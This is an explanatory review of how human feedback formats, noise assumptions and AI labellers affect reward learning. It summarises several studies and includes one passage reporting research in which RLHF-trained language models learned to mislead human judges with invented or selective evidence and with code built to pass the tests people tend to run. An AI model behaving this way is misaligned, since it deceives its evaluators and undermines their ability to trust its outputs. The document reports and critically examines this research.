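A pairwise comparison records which two items the labeller saw, but a demonstration doesn't record what else the person could have done, so the software has to be given an assumption about it. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing that the shelf also has a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot programmed to assume that the shopper saw both packets will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging and high prices.

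Suppose the robot initially assigns a 50% probability to the flashy packet being worth two points more to the shopper than the other packet, and 50% to it being worth two points less. If the shopper saw only one packet, the purchase should leave the first probability at 50%, but a robot that wrongly assumes the shopper chose between both will raise it to 88%.

Freedman and colleagues tested several versions of this mistake in four simulated grids containing lava. A simulated person gave the best demonstration available to them, and a robot interpreted it using the wrong option set. The table shows the average regret, which is the reward the robot lost compared with using the correct set, over 24 trials of each kind. A negative number means the mistake happened to help.

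| Could the person give the best demonstration? | Options the robot assumed | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Too few | 0.04 |
| Yes | Too many | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some missing, some extra | −0.001 |
| No | Too many | 0.23 |
| No | Some missing, some extra | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most mistakes were harmless. The high average in the last row comes from a few trials with very high regret, up to 24.7.

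The first two rows mirror each other because swapping the person's option set with the robot's turns one mistake into the other and reverses its effect. If both mistakes are equally likely and the person would give the same demonstration either way, the expected regret is zero.

In the last row, the robot can learn the opposite of what the person wants. Suppose the person can demonstrate only two routes, both long and through lava, and picks the one with slightly less lava. If the robot leaves out the other long route but assumes that shorter, safer routes were available, the chosen route is the worst of the options it considers, so the robot concludes that the person likes long journeys and lava.

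Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few. If the robot's set includes everything the person could have done, it also includes something worse than what they chose, which rules out the complete reversal. But the error with the peanuts also came from assuming too many options, so the rule can limit the damage but not prevent it.

Comparisons are less prone to this problem, but they don't avoid it entirely. If a labeller reads the first answer carefully, skims the second and chooses the first, the software will treat a strong passage near the end of the second as something the labeller saw and rejected.

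### When the software assumes the wrong noise level

The formula also needs a value for β, and developers often set it to 1 for every format. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) shows that overestimating people's reliability does more harm than underestimating it.

Suppose a labeller picks the worse of two items whose rewards differ by one point. The formula gives this mistake a probability of 27% if β = 1, but only about 0.005% if β = 10. At β = 10, the software will therefore rate almost any other explanation as more likely, including a completely different set of preferences. The true preferences become exponentially less likely as the assumed β rises.

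If the person never makes mistakes, a low β does less harm. The true reward still fits the answers at least as well as any other. The software is just less certain about it than it could be, so it may need more answers. At β = 0, it learns nothing.

Ghosal and colleagues estimated β by giving people a known goal and measuring how well their feedback matched it. In simulated grids, they used four practice goals with five pieces of feedback each, then tried to learn a new goal from five more pieces. When the simulated person was very unreliable, using the estimated β worked much better than assuming β = 1, and about as well as knowing the true value.

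Adjusting the noise level also helped when the simulated person was short-sighted or paid too much attention to extreme rewards, even though the formula doesn't describe either bias. It didn't help when the simulated person was too optimistic. For many of the biases, learning was still much worse than with an accurate model of the bias, because adjusting the noise level doesn't correct errors that always go in the same direction.

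Seven people also tried the method. They gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five goals, using controls that the researchers deliberately made slippery. Estimating β improved learning from the demonstrations but made little difference to learning from the comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was particularly large when the software could choose between the two formats.

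The size of these effects is uncertain because only seven people took part. The method also requires people to pursue a goal that the developer already knows. This is easy to arrange when the goal is to reach squares of a certain colour, but much harder when it is to write a helpful answer.

#### Noise can change which format is best

Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations always carry more information than comparisons when people are reliable, as one might expect, since a demonstration is a choice among many options. They found that this doesn't always hold for unreliable people, even if they are equally unreliable in both formats.

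For example, suppose a robot can take 1,000 routes. The person has one favourite, worth one point more than any other route, and the robot has narrowed it down to four candidates. It can ask the person either to demonstrate a route or to compare two of the candidates.

| Reliability | Demonstration | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| β = 10 | 1.9 bits | 0.5 bits |
| β = 3 | 0.03 bits | 0.36 bits |

The person demonstrates their favourite route 96% of the time at β = 10, but only 2% of the time at β = 3, when they nearly always show one of the 996 routes the robot has already ruled out. The comparison is better at β = 3 because it removes those routes from the person's options.

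This complicates the common practice of starting with demonstrations and then moving on to comparisons, as DemPref does. Jeon and colleagues found that order best in their simulations, but it may not be best for someone who struggles with the controls.

It also limits the advice to underestimate β. A low estimate is fairly safe for interpreting an answer, but it can lead to choosing the wrong query. In one simulation by Ghosal and colleagues, demonstrations were very unreliable (β = 0.1) and comparisons very reliable (β = 10). Software that assumed β = 1 for both underestimated how reliable the comparisons were, and correcting the β values it used to choose queries made a large difference.

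### Three formats with one minute each

These results all depend on a model of human error. *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* (Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues, 2018) compared formats with real people, allowing equal time for each format. The software used helps someone find the best of many options, such as job offers that differ in salary and working conditions.

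After each answer, the software estimates how much the person would like every option and how uncertain each estimate is. It then introduces a new option that has a good chance of beating the best one so far. The formats differ in what the person does with it:

- **Pairwise comparison:** compare it with the current favourite.
- **Ranking:** insert it into an ordered list of everything seen so far.
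- **Clustering:** choose a single best option and sort the rest into groups, such as good and bad.
- **Top-rank:** rank the best few options and leave the others in one group.

#### Simulated users

Zintgraf and colleagues first simulated users with randomly generated preferences over five objectives, with 100 runs per condition. Ranking, clustering and top-rank all found better options than pairwise comparison did for the same number of queries. Full ranking generally did best, but with a lot of noise it wasn't significantly better than clustering or top-rank.

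Part of the explanation is that ranking queries have more possible answers as options are added. The tenth option can go in any of ten places, so placing it can give up to 3.3 bits of information, while comparing it only with the current favourite gives at most one bit.

The simulation also understated the effort that larger formats require. For every new option, the simulated user judged the whole list again with fresh random errors, and the software kept the earlier answers as well. The simulation didn't count this extra work. A real person would probably only place the new option, without providing the repeated judgements.

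#### Fifty crowd workers

The researchers then recruited 50 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to choose between job offers. The jobs differed in salary, length of probation and number of days working from home. Each worker read a description of what an imaginary person wanted, then spent one minute using each of three formats in random order. The study left out top-rank.

Workers answered about 15 pairwise queries per minute, but only eight to ten ranking or clustering queries. All three formats led to similarly good results.

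The result depends on how one counts the feedback. Eight to ten ranking queries produce an ordered list of nine to eleven jobs, which implies 36 to 55 pairwise comparisons.

| Needed for a similar result | Pairwise comparison | Ranking | More efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | 15 | 8–10 | Ranking |
| Pairs | 15, plus any that follow by transitivity | 36–55 | Pairwise comparison |
| Human time | 1 minute | 1 minute | Neither |

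In this study, ranking reduced the number of queries needed by a third or more but saved no time, so counting only queries could overstate its benefit.

The tie applies to finding one good option. A reward model also has to score bad and mediocre items correctly, and in the simulations ranking gave more accurate estimates across the whole range. Ranking might therefore be better for training a reward model, but that advantage would not have shown up in this study.

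People's opinions of the formats didn't follow efficiency either. Ranking was the most common first choice, although people were slightly more likely to say it took too much effort. They most often felt that the software understood them when they used pairwise comparison. Clustering was the least popular, although the researchers had expected it to be the easiest.

#### Two traffic experts

Two experts from the city of Amsterdam also used the software to choose settings for traffic lights in a busy area. They had 75 options, each scored on 11 measures of delays and queues, and could stop when satisfied.

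| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First format | Pairwise comparison | Ranking |
| Pairwise comparison | 22 queries in 4:06 | 20 queries in 2:37 |
| Ranking | 8 queries in 1:43 | 12 queries in 6:14 |

Both experts preferred ranking because it made the options easier to compare. They reached the same setting by ranking but different settings by comparing pairs. Each spent longer on whichever format came first, so getting used to the problem probably explains much of the difference in time. Only one expert tried each order, so the study can't show which format is faster.

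### Six kinds of simulated feedback

In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) compared more formats than any of these studies, but without human labellers. They trained reward models on six kinds of feedback, then used those models to train policies in ten simulated environments, including walking robots and motorway driving.

They started with short clips from policies at different stages of training. Since every environment had a true reward, a program could generate the feedback:

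- **Ratings:** the program divided the range of total rewards into ten equal bands and scored each clip from 1 to 10.
- **Comparisons:** it preferred the clip with the higher reward, and skipped pairs that were nearly equal.
- **Demonstrations:** a well-trained policy showed what to do from the same starting points.
- **Corrections:** the program paired the original clip with the trained policy's attempt, if that attempt was better.
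- **Descriptions:** it grouped similar moments of behaviour and gave each group its average reward.
- **Descriptive preferences:** it compared two of these groups.

In the researchers' version of the choice formula, all ten possible ratings of a clip stand for that same clip. They therefore have equal reward, so the formula makes a 9 as likely as a 2, however good the clip is. In practice, Metz and colleagues trained the reward model to predict the ratings directly, using the squared error. They did the same for descriptions. For the other four formats they used the Bradley-Terry penalty, pairing each demonstration with random behaviour.

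With error-free feedback, descriptions and descriptive preferences generally led to the best policies, though demonstrations did best in one swimming task. Pairwise comparison had no general advantage. In three environments, some formats matched the policy trained on the true reward, but in others, such as controlling a four-legged robot, every format fell well short of it.

These results compare the formats at 10,000 clips or groups each, without equalizing the effort required. At three seconds each, 10,000 comparisons would take a little over eight hours. If a demonstration took 30 seconds, 10,000 would take 83 hours. Few people could perform as well as the trained policy.

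Descriptions may be even harder to collect, and Metz and colleagues acknowledge that collecting them from people is difficult. The program calculated each group's average reward exactly, whereas a person would have to judge an average of many robot positions and movements, and that average might not match any single moment. CLRVis and interactive groupwise comparison are attempts to solve a similar problem.

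#### The effect of noise

The researchers then added random errors to the rewards behind the program's ratings, comparisons and descriptions, and to the positions and movements recorded in the demonstrations.

Descriptions held up best, both in how closely the reward model matched the true reward and in how well the policy performed. Ratings and comparisons lost more accuracy. Reward models trained on demonstrations changed less, but they matched the true reward poorly to begin with.

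Moderate noise sometimes improved the policies trained on corrections. Metz and colleagues suggest that the noise kept the reward model from giving too much weight to tiny differences between clips.

The order of the formats could easily be different with people. There is no obvious way to decide how much noise in a robot's movements matches a given error in a rating, and the researchers encourage studies with human subjects to find realistic values.

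They also found that the reward model that best matched the true reward didn't necessarily produce the best policy. For a simulated humanoid, reward models that correlated only weakly with the true reward still trained policies almost as good as the one trained on the true reward. Researchers who measure only the accuracy of the learned reward, as in many of the simulations, may therefore pick the wrong format.

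#### Combining all six

Metz and colleagues combined the formats by averaging the predictions of all six reward models. In a second version, they gave more weight to the models with less uncertain predictions.

For the HalfCheetah robot, the combination matched the best single format and clearly beat the average. For another walking robot, it did no better than the average and sometimes did worse. Preliminary tests suggested that combining a few selected formats worked better than using all six.

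Averaging helps when the models make different mistakes, because these partly cancel out, but not much when one model is good and the others are poor. A developer who already knows which format works best would gain little from averaging, but it could give one who doesn't know some protection against relying on a poor format.

### Letting the software choose the format

Instead of collecting every kind of feedback, software can decide which to request next. Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues (2022), in *INQUIRE*, present a system that chooses between demonstrations, corrections, pairwise comparisons and yes/no ratings of a single behaviour. It works like this:

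1. The software samples many behaviours that are possible from the robot's current position, and many sets of preferences that the person might have.
2. For each format, it finds the query with the highest expected information gain.
3. It divides each of these gains by the logarithm of the format's cost.
4. It asks the query with the highest result, updates its estimate of the person's preferences and starts again.

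The same measure also works for rankings, and *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (2021) uses it to decide which items to put in one.

In their tests, Fitzgerald and colleagues gave demonstrations a cost of 20, corrections 15, comparisons 10 and yes/no ratings 5. Here is one choice with these costs and invented information gains:

| Best query in each format | Gain | Cost | Gain ÷ log(cost) | Gain ÷ cost |
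|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 0.90 bits | 20 | 0.300 | 0.045 |
| Correction | 0.80 bits | 15 | 0.295 | 0.053 |
| Pairwise comparison | 0.75 bits | 10 | **0.326** | 0.075 |
| Yes/no rating | 0.50 bits | 5 | 0.311 | **0.100** |

INQUIRE would select the comparison. It would select the demonstration if cost didn't matter, and the yes/no rating if it maximised information per unit of cost.

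Because the calculation divides by the logarithm of the cost, a demonstration that costs four times as much as a yes/no rating needs less than twice the information to be chosen. The choice also depends on the unit of cost. If the costs in the table are in minutes, converting them to seconds changes the choice to the demonstration. The calculation fails at a cost of exactly 1, because log(1) is zero. Dividing by the cost itself would avoid both problems and match the count per minute of human time.

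#### What INQUIRE chose

Fitzgerald and colleagues tested INQUIRE on four simulated problems, including landing a spacecraft and arranging toppings on a pizza. When all the formats cost the same, INQUIRE usually asked for one demonstration and then switched to comparisons. In a problem without demonstrations, it asked for 14 to 18 corrections first. With the assigned costs, it asked for more yes/no ratings.

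On average across the problems, INQUIRE learned better than DemPref and better than systems that used only one format. Its advantage was clearest when the robot had to ask every question from the same starting position. A second demonstration from that position is likely to be almost identical to the first, but INQUIRE can switch to another format.

A program gave all the feedback, and INQUIRE used the same β of 20 for every format. Work by Ghosal and colleagues suggests that using one β for every format is risky when people give the feedback. If someone is much worse at demonstrating than at comparing, a shared β will make the system overestimate what it can learn from a demonstration.

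The costs weren't measured either. Fitzgerald and colleagues intend them as an example, and say real costs could reflect time or mental effort. Koppol, Admoni and Simmons, who all also worked on INQUIRE, address the human side of this choice in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans* (2021). Reported effort would be a better basis for the costs than round numbers, but it isn't a complete guide. The crowd workers who tried three formats liked ranking most, even though they more often found it too much effort.

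### The formats side by side

The table gives the figures for each format. The information column shows the maximum for a labeller who makes no mistakes, when every possible answer is equally likely beforehand. The times and error rates come from different people judging different material, so a lower number doesn't necessarily mean a better format. Some times per answer are estimates from totals.

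| Format | What the person does | Most information per answer | Measured time | Measured noise | Main failure | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | Picks the better of two items | 1 bit | 3–5 seconds for short clips, 7 minutes for long answers | 6–44% errors or disagreement on seven crowd tasks | Leaves out reasons and strength of preference | Christiano and colleagues taught a robot backflips with 900 answers |
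| Comparison with the best so far | Compares each new item with the current favourite | 1 bit | About 4 seconds for job offers | Unmeasured | One mistake can create many wrong pairs | Five people trained better policies than with separate pairs in the study by Hwang and colleagues |
| Best and worst of four | Picks the two extremes | 3.6 bits | Unmeasured | Unmeasured | Leaves the middle items unordered | Calculations only |
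| Ranking | Puts several items in order | 4.6 bits for four items, 18.5 for nine | 6–8 seconds to add a job offer to a list | 27% disagreement on derived pairs for InstructGPT | One oversight affects several pairs | Zintgraf and colleagues found a tie with pairs for equal time |
| Grouped judgement | Forms or checks groups, then orders them | 1 bit for two groups, 4.6 for four, plus any regrouping | 6–8 seconds to sort a job offer into a group | 11% of derived pairs wrong | A misplaced item gets many wrong labels | Ten experts trained better policies on average for Kompatscher and colleagues, but not significantly |
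| Score | Grades one item | 2.8 bits on a seven-point scale | 7–66 seconds on six crowd tasks | 17–42% errors or disagreement after conversion to pairs | Standards differ and drift | Shah and colleagues found more errors than with comparisons on six of seven tasks |
| Thumbs up or down | Presses a button | 1 bit | Unmeasured | Unmeasured | The people who click may be unusual | Ethayarajh and colleagues trained policies successfully on yes/no labels |
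| Strength of preference | Picks the better item and says how much better it is | 2.6 bits with three strengths | Unmeasured | Agreement of 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect | People disagree about strength | Wang and colleagues gained about one percentage point in reward model accuracy |
| Rubric or checklist | Answers a question for each criterion | 1 bit per yes/no criterion | About 5 minutes for legal work, averaged with comparisons | Unmeasured | Misses anything not on the list | No direct test of time saved |
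| Demonstration | Performs the task | About 10 bits for 1,000 possible behaviours | About 7 hours for professional documents | Unmeasured | The person may lack the skill | Fifteen people preferred DemPref's mix of formats to demonstrations alone |
| Correction | Changes part of what the system did | Depends on how many changes are possible | Unmeasured | Unmeasured | Other mistakes may remain | Mehta and Losey found that corrections helped in simulation |

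## When the judgement itself is hard, and when an AI gives it

A good format reduces the work of giving an answer without making the item easier to understand. A labeller who doesn't know that a drug interacts with another medicine will favour the wrong dose when comparing, ranking or scoring answers, and would write the same dose in a demonstration.

### More answers can make the result worse

Asking more labellers to judge a pair makes the majority more reliable if most labellers would judge it correctly, but less reliable if most would get it wrong. The table shows how often the majority picks the worse item when labellers answer independently.

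| Number of labellers | 40% of labellers get it wrong | 60% of labellers get it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% |
| 5 | 32% | 68% |
| 25 | 15% | 85% |
| 101 | 2% | 98% |

If 60% of the answers are wrong, a Bradley-Terry model fitted to this pair alone will score the worse item about 0.41 points higher. Collecting more answers makes that estimate more precise but doesn't correct it.

Repeating the question doesn't show which column a pair belongs in, because two labellers disagree 48% of the time in both. The formula for information, 1 − H(e), also gives 0.03 bits per answer in both columns, because anyone who knew that labellers were usually wrong could reverse their answers. Developers rarely know this, so bits per minute is a fair measure of a format only when labellers are right more often than not.

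### What a label reveals when attention is limited

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models labellers who process only part of the relevant information. The probability that a labeller prefers A to B is

P(A beats B) = σ(η + βΔ)

where σ is the S-shaped Bradley-Terry curve and

- Δ is how much better A would seem if the labeller had considered everything relevant;
- β is how much of that difference gets through, with 0 meaning none of it;
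- η is a default, a pull towards one answer for some other reason, such as its position on the screen or a familiar layout.

The usual Bradley-Terry model has no default and uses the same β for every pair. In Xing's model, the default and β can both vary between pairs. The formula draws on an economic theory called rational inattention, in which people weigh the value of more information against the effort of getting it. Xing presents the theory as motivation for the formula rather than a full derivation of it.

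In this model, labellers can give the same answers for two very different pairs. If Δ is 0.1 and β is 1, the items are nearly equal. If Δ is 4 and β is 0.025, one item is far better but the difference is hard to see. In both cases βΔ is 0.1, so labellers pick the better item 52% of the time, and an ordinary reward model gives the two items in each pair nearly equal scores.

With full attention, a single answer about the second pair would be right 98% of the time. With β at 0.025, Xing's lower bound implies that identifying the better item with 95% reliability takes at least 325 answers, even if the developer already knows β and the size of the difference. Halving β roughly quadruples the number of answers needed.

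That calculation assumes there is no default. If the worse answer has a more familiar layout and η is −0.5, the total becomes −0.4 and 60% of labellers choose wrongly. Collecting more of their choices then leads to the wrong result, as in the table.

#### What the answers can recover

The answers reveal only the total, η + βΔ. Xing proves that any set of rewards, however wrong, can fit the answers perfectly with some choice of defaults. A larger reward model or more answers of the same kind can't resolve this ambiguity.

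If raters have no defaults and pay the same attention to every pair, the Bradley-Terry model recovers the true rewards up to a change of scale. If their attention varies but never falls to zero, the majority still favours the better item in each pair, but we can't recover how much better it is.

Even then, fitting one score per item can produce the wrong order. Suppose A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and labellers compare each pair equally often:

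| Pair | β | Labellers who pick the better item |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.4 | 60% |
| A and C | 0.2 | 60% |
| B and C | 2 | 88% |

The majority is correct for every pair, but the Bradley-Terry model gives B a score of 1.11, A 0.98 and C 0. B ranks first because its advantage over C is easy to see, while A's larger advantage over C is not.

Developers can detect this kind of distortion by adding up the log odds, η + βΔ, around a loop of comparisons. From A to B, B to C and back to A, the total is 0.4 + 2 − 0.4 = 2. It would be zero if one score per item explained the judgements. A total of zero doesn't rule out bias, however, because a steady preference for concise answers, for example, can fit a single score perfectly.

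#### Evidence from votes and tilted bars

Xing applied this test to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two language models. Removing ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 32 models. The best-fitting set of scores, one per model, left about 4.2% of the variation in log odds unexplained, compared with the 2.5% expected from random error (p = 0.008).

This rules out a perfect fit, but one score per model still worked well, losing only 0.0034 bits per vote. Limited attention may not be the cause. Xing points out that pooling the votes across many prompts and users could produce the same pattern. The result also weakened when ties counted as half a win for each model (p = 0.06).

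The other case study used data from an existing experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. Some people were six times as sensitive to the difference as others. Participants took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. One response time gave 0.035 bits of information about the size of the difference, while the choice gave almost none.

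Xing therefore recommends that labelling platforms record response times, which would require no extra work from the labeller. He also advises developers not to assume that an even split means two items are equally good, especially when safety is at stake. More votes on such a pair may be less useful than more time or help for each labeller.

Response times may not identify the most dangerous pairs, though. The differences between the bars were always visible, even when they were small. But someone who has never heard of a drug interaction may choose the wrong answer quickly and confidently.

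### Wrong answers that people approve

Training can make this problem worse if it rewards answers for looking right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two small language models with about seven billion parameters each.

The researchers used reinforcement learning to train two models, one that answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and one that wrote programs. They then asked people to judge output from before and after the training, without saying which was which. For the passages, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per answer and earned $3 for a correct judgement or $1.50 for a wrong one. For the programs, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

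The reading model had two versions, one trained with a reward model based on judgements of similar arguments and the other with a reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes. The programming model was rewarded when its programs passed two simple tests, which imitated how people checked them.

| Task and reward | Wrong judgements, before → after | Wrong answers approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|
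| Reading, judgements of arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People approved more answers after training, but the answers were hardly more accurate. The reading model had learned to support wrong answers with invented or selective evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the tests people tended to try. The judges spent about as long on the new answers as on the old ones, so less effort doesn't explain the rise in approvals.

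In the first row, people were wrong more than half the time, so collecting more judgements of those answers would have made the majority verdict less accurate on many of the questions.

#### Problems with the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original paper's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post on the blog of ICLR, the conference that published the paper. They found that the reward models for the reading task were never given the passage, so these models could score an argument only on how convincing it sounded. The model being trained was usually given a small part of the passage, and in about 86% to 88% of cases that part didn't contain enough information to answer the question.

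Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with Chatbot Arena votes, using a newer model and giving both models the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. They didn't test the other two versions or repeat the human study. They report in their post that Wen and colleagues defended the missing text as a realistic limit on what supervisors can check.

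The human error rates are still evidence that people approve persuasive wrong answers, but it is now unclear how often ordinary training produces such answers. In Xing's terms, a reward model that isn't given the passage has a β close to zero for correctness, so the experiment may show what happens in an extreme case.

Wen and colleagues asked people only how confident they were that an answer was correct. They suggest that more detailed feedback might be more reliable, but didn't test this.

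The tasks have also become much longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures AI systems by how long their tasks take human experts, and in May 2026 METR added a warning that its results above 16 hours were unreliable. If judging a task longer than 16 hours took the same share of the time needed to do it as in Patwardhan and colleagues' study of professional documents, a single comparison would take more than two hours.

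### Letting an AI label the easy items

An AI labeller can answer the same queries as a person at a small fraction of the cost, as in the robot experiment by Katkuri and colleagues. People can then spend their time on the items that are difficult for the AI and on checking the rest.

Suppose a developer needs labels for 10,000 pairs of long answers. At seven minutes each, people would need about 1,167 hours. If an AI labels 8,000 of the pairs and people label the hard ones that remain, the developer can either save 80% of that time or use all of it and have people spend 35 minutes on each hard pair.

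#### Small models weighted by confidence

Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, show how far a few human labels might stretch. They trained a small language model on 30% of the human comparisons in a dataset and had it label the other 70%. A larger model then learned from those labels, with more weight on the ones the small model was confident about:

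weight = 2 × (σ(gap) − 0.5)

where the gap is the difference between the small model's scores for the two answers. A gap of 0.1 gives a weight of 0.05 and a gap of 3 gives 0.91, so the second pair counts about 18 times as much.

They measured success by how often a separate reward model rated the trained model's answer higher than the answer the same model gave before preference training. The table gives averages over four datasets, two of which were subsets of a third.

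| Model family | All human labels | 30% human labels, rest from the small model |
|---|---|---|
| OPT | 66.4% | 68.8% |
| Qwen | 65.1% | 70.6% |

In another test, using 20% of the human labels gave a score of 70.3%, compared with 69.7% using all of them. This difference is too small to mean much, because each result comes from a single run, and elsewhere in the paper models trained on all the human labels scored 71.9% and 72.7% on what appears to be the same dataset.

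The small models' labels worked better even though they matched the human labels only 63% to 69% of the time. This may be because a model trained on thousands of answers averages out individual mistakes, though it would still learn any bias that most of the labellers shared. No person judged the final answers, so the test can't show whether people would prefer them, and a reward model with the same bias as the labels wouldn't detect that bias.

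The weighting also reduces the influence of pairs the small model can't separate. Some are near-ties and should get little weight, but others may contain a serious error that is hard to notice.

#### Choosing who labels what

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two ways to combine people and AI labellers. Both can label every item, or a procedure can assign each item to one or the other. Miranda and colleagues proposed this kind of routing for preference data in *Hybrid Preferences* (2024). The simplest form of routing sends an item to a person whenever the AI labeller's confidence falls below a threshold.

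Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) found in *Human-AI Complementarity* that, for checking facts, combining human and AI ratings according to the AI's confidence worked better than using either alone. A larger study by Shi, Christ and colleagues, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), which Jain also worked on, had less encouraging results. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, including whether an answer was deceptive or an AI agent's plan was unsafe.

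Groups of three people, deciding by the most common answer, were right 62.5% of the time. Anthropic's model Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time. They often failed on different questions:

| Who was right | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| People only | 12.7% |
| Sonnet only | 15.5% |
| At least one of them | 78.0% |

A perfect router would therefore have reached 78.0%. The researchers tested routing rules on 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and labellers. Even the best rule for each combination did 0.3 percentage points worse on average than the better of the two sources alone. This average overstates how well routing works, because the researchers picked the best rule after seeing the test results.

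Routing is difficult because it requires identifying the AI's mistakes in advance. Always trusting Sonnet already gives the right answer on 55% of the questions that only one side got right. Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for a correct answer than for a wrong one about 73% of the time, where 50% would be chance.

The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other. Jain and colleagues studied one kind of task, while Shi and colleagues fitted each rule to several kinds of task at once and chose questions that were hard for AI. Some of their combinations did improve accuracy, so a developer could test a router on a particular task before relying on it. Neither study shows how routed preference labels affect a trained policy.

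### The AI labeller's own biases

The main objection to AI labels is that they repeat the labeller model's biases, such as a preference for long answers, across thousands of pairs.

A second AI labeller offers only limited protection against the first one's errors. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between the errors of Sonnet and Google's Gemini, compared with 0.41 between the errors of people and either model. At least one of the two models was right on 74.9% of the questions. When people were paired with either model, at least one of the pair was right on between 78.1% and 79.1%.

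Defenders of AI labels can reply that people are biased too, and that some don't try very hard. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) argues that without monitoring, people will give random answers to save effort. The reply has some merit, but random answers add noise rather than a systematic bias like a model's preference for long answers.

A better reply is that developers can measure the bias by having people check a sample of the AI's labels. The sample has to include labels the AI was confident about, because a system that routes by confidence never sends those to a person. Suppose 5% of the 8,000 AI labels in the earlier example are wrong. Checking 200 at random would find about ten errors, giving an estimated error rate between roughly 2% and 8%. At seven minutes per pair, this would take about 23 hours.

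This works only if the people checking can see the errors. If they share the AI's bias or its gaps in knowledge, the check will make the labels look better than they are. Preferences are harder to check than facts because, as *How Humans Help LLMs* points out, people can legitimately disagree about which answer is better.

### Formats for the remaining human work

Researchers have not compared feedback formats for this division of labour, so anyone choosing a format has to rely partly on inference from other studies.

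The obvious way to check an AI's labels is to give people the same query the AI answered and hide its answer. Tests support hiding the answer. In the study by Shi and colleagues, people working alone correctly answered 36.7% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong, but only 20.6% when they saw a list of possible answers from the model. The drop was similar with a method that split the question into smaller parts and filled in many of them. The comparisons in that study were not randomised, but Jain and colleagues also found that people relied too much on an AI that showed its verdict, confidence and explanation. Showing only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust.

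For pairs that the AI labeller can't decide, a comparison with marked passages or a correction seems more suitable than a plain choice. Marking passages takes little extra time, and a correction records what was wrong. These formats may also help people notice hidden errors, but that is an inference. It is also an inference that rubrics, or splitting answers into separate claims as DxHF does, would help in this way, though both might draw attention to details that a labeller would otherwise skip.

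Long rankings and grouped judgements are probably less useful here. A ranking saves reading time, but the judge still has to understand each item, and a grouped judgement may label items that nobody has examined closely.
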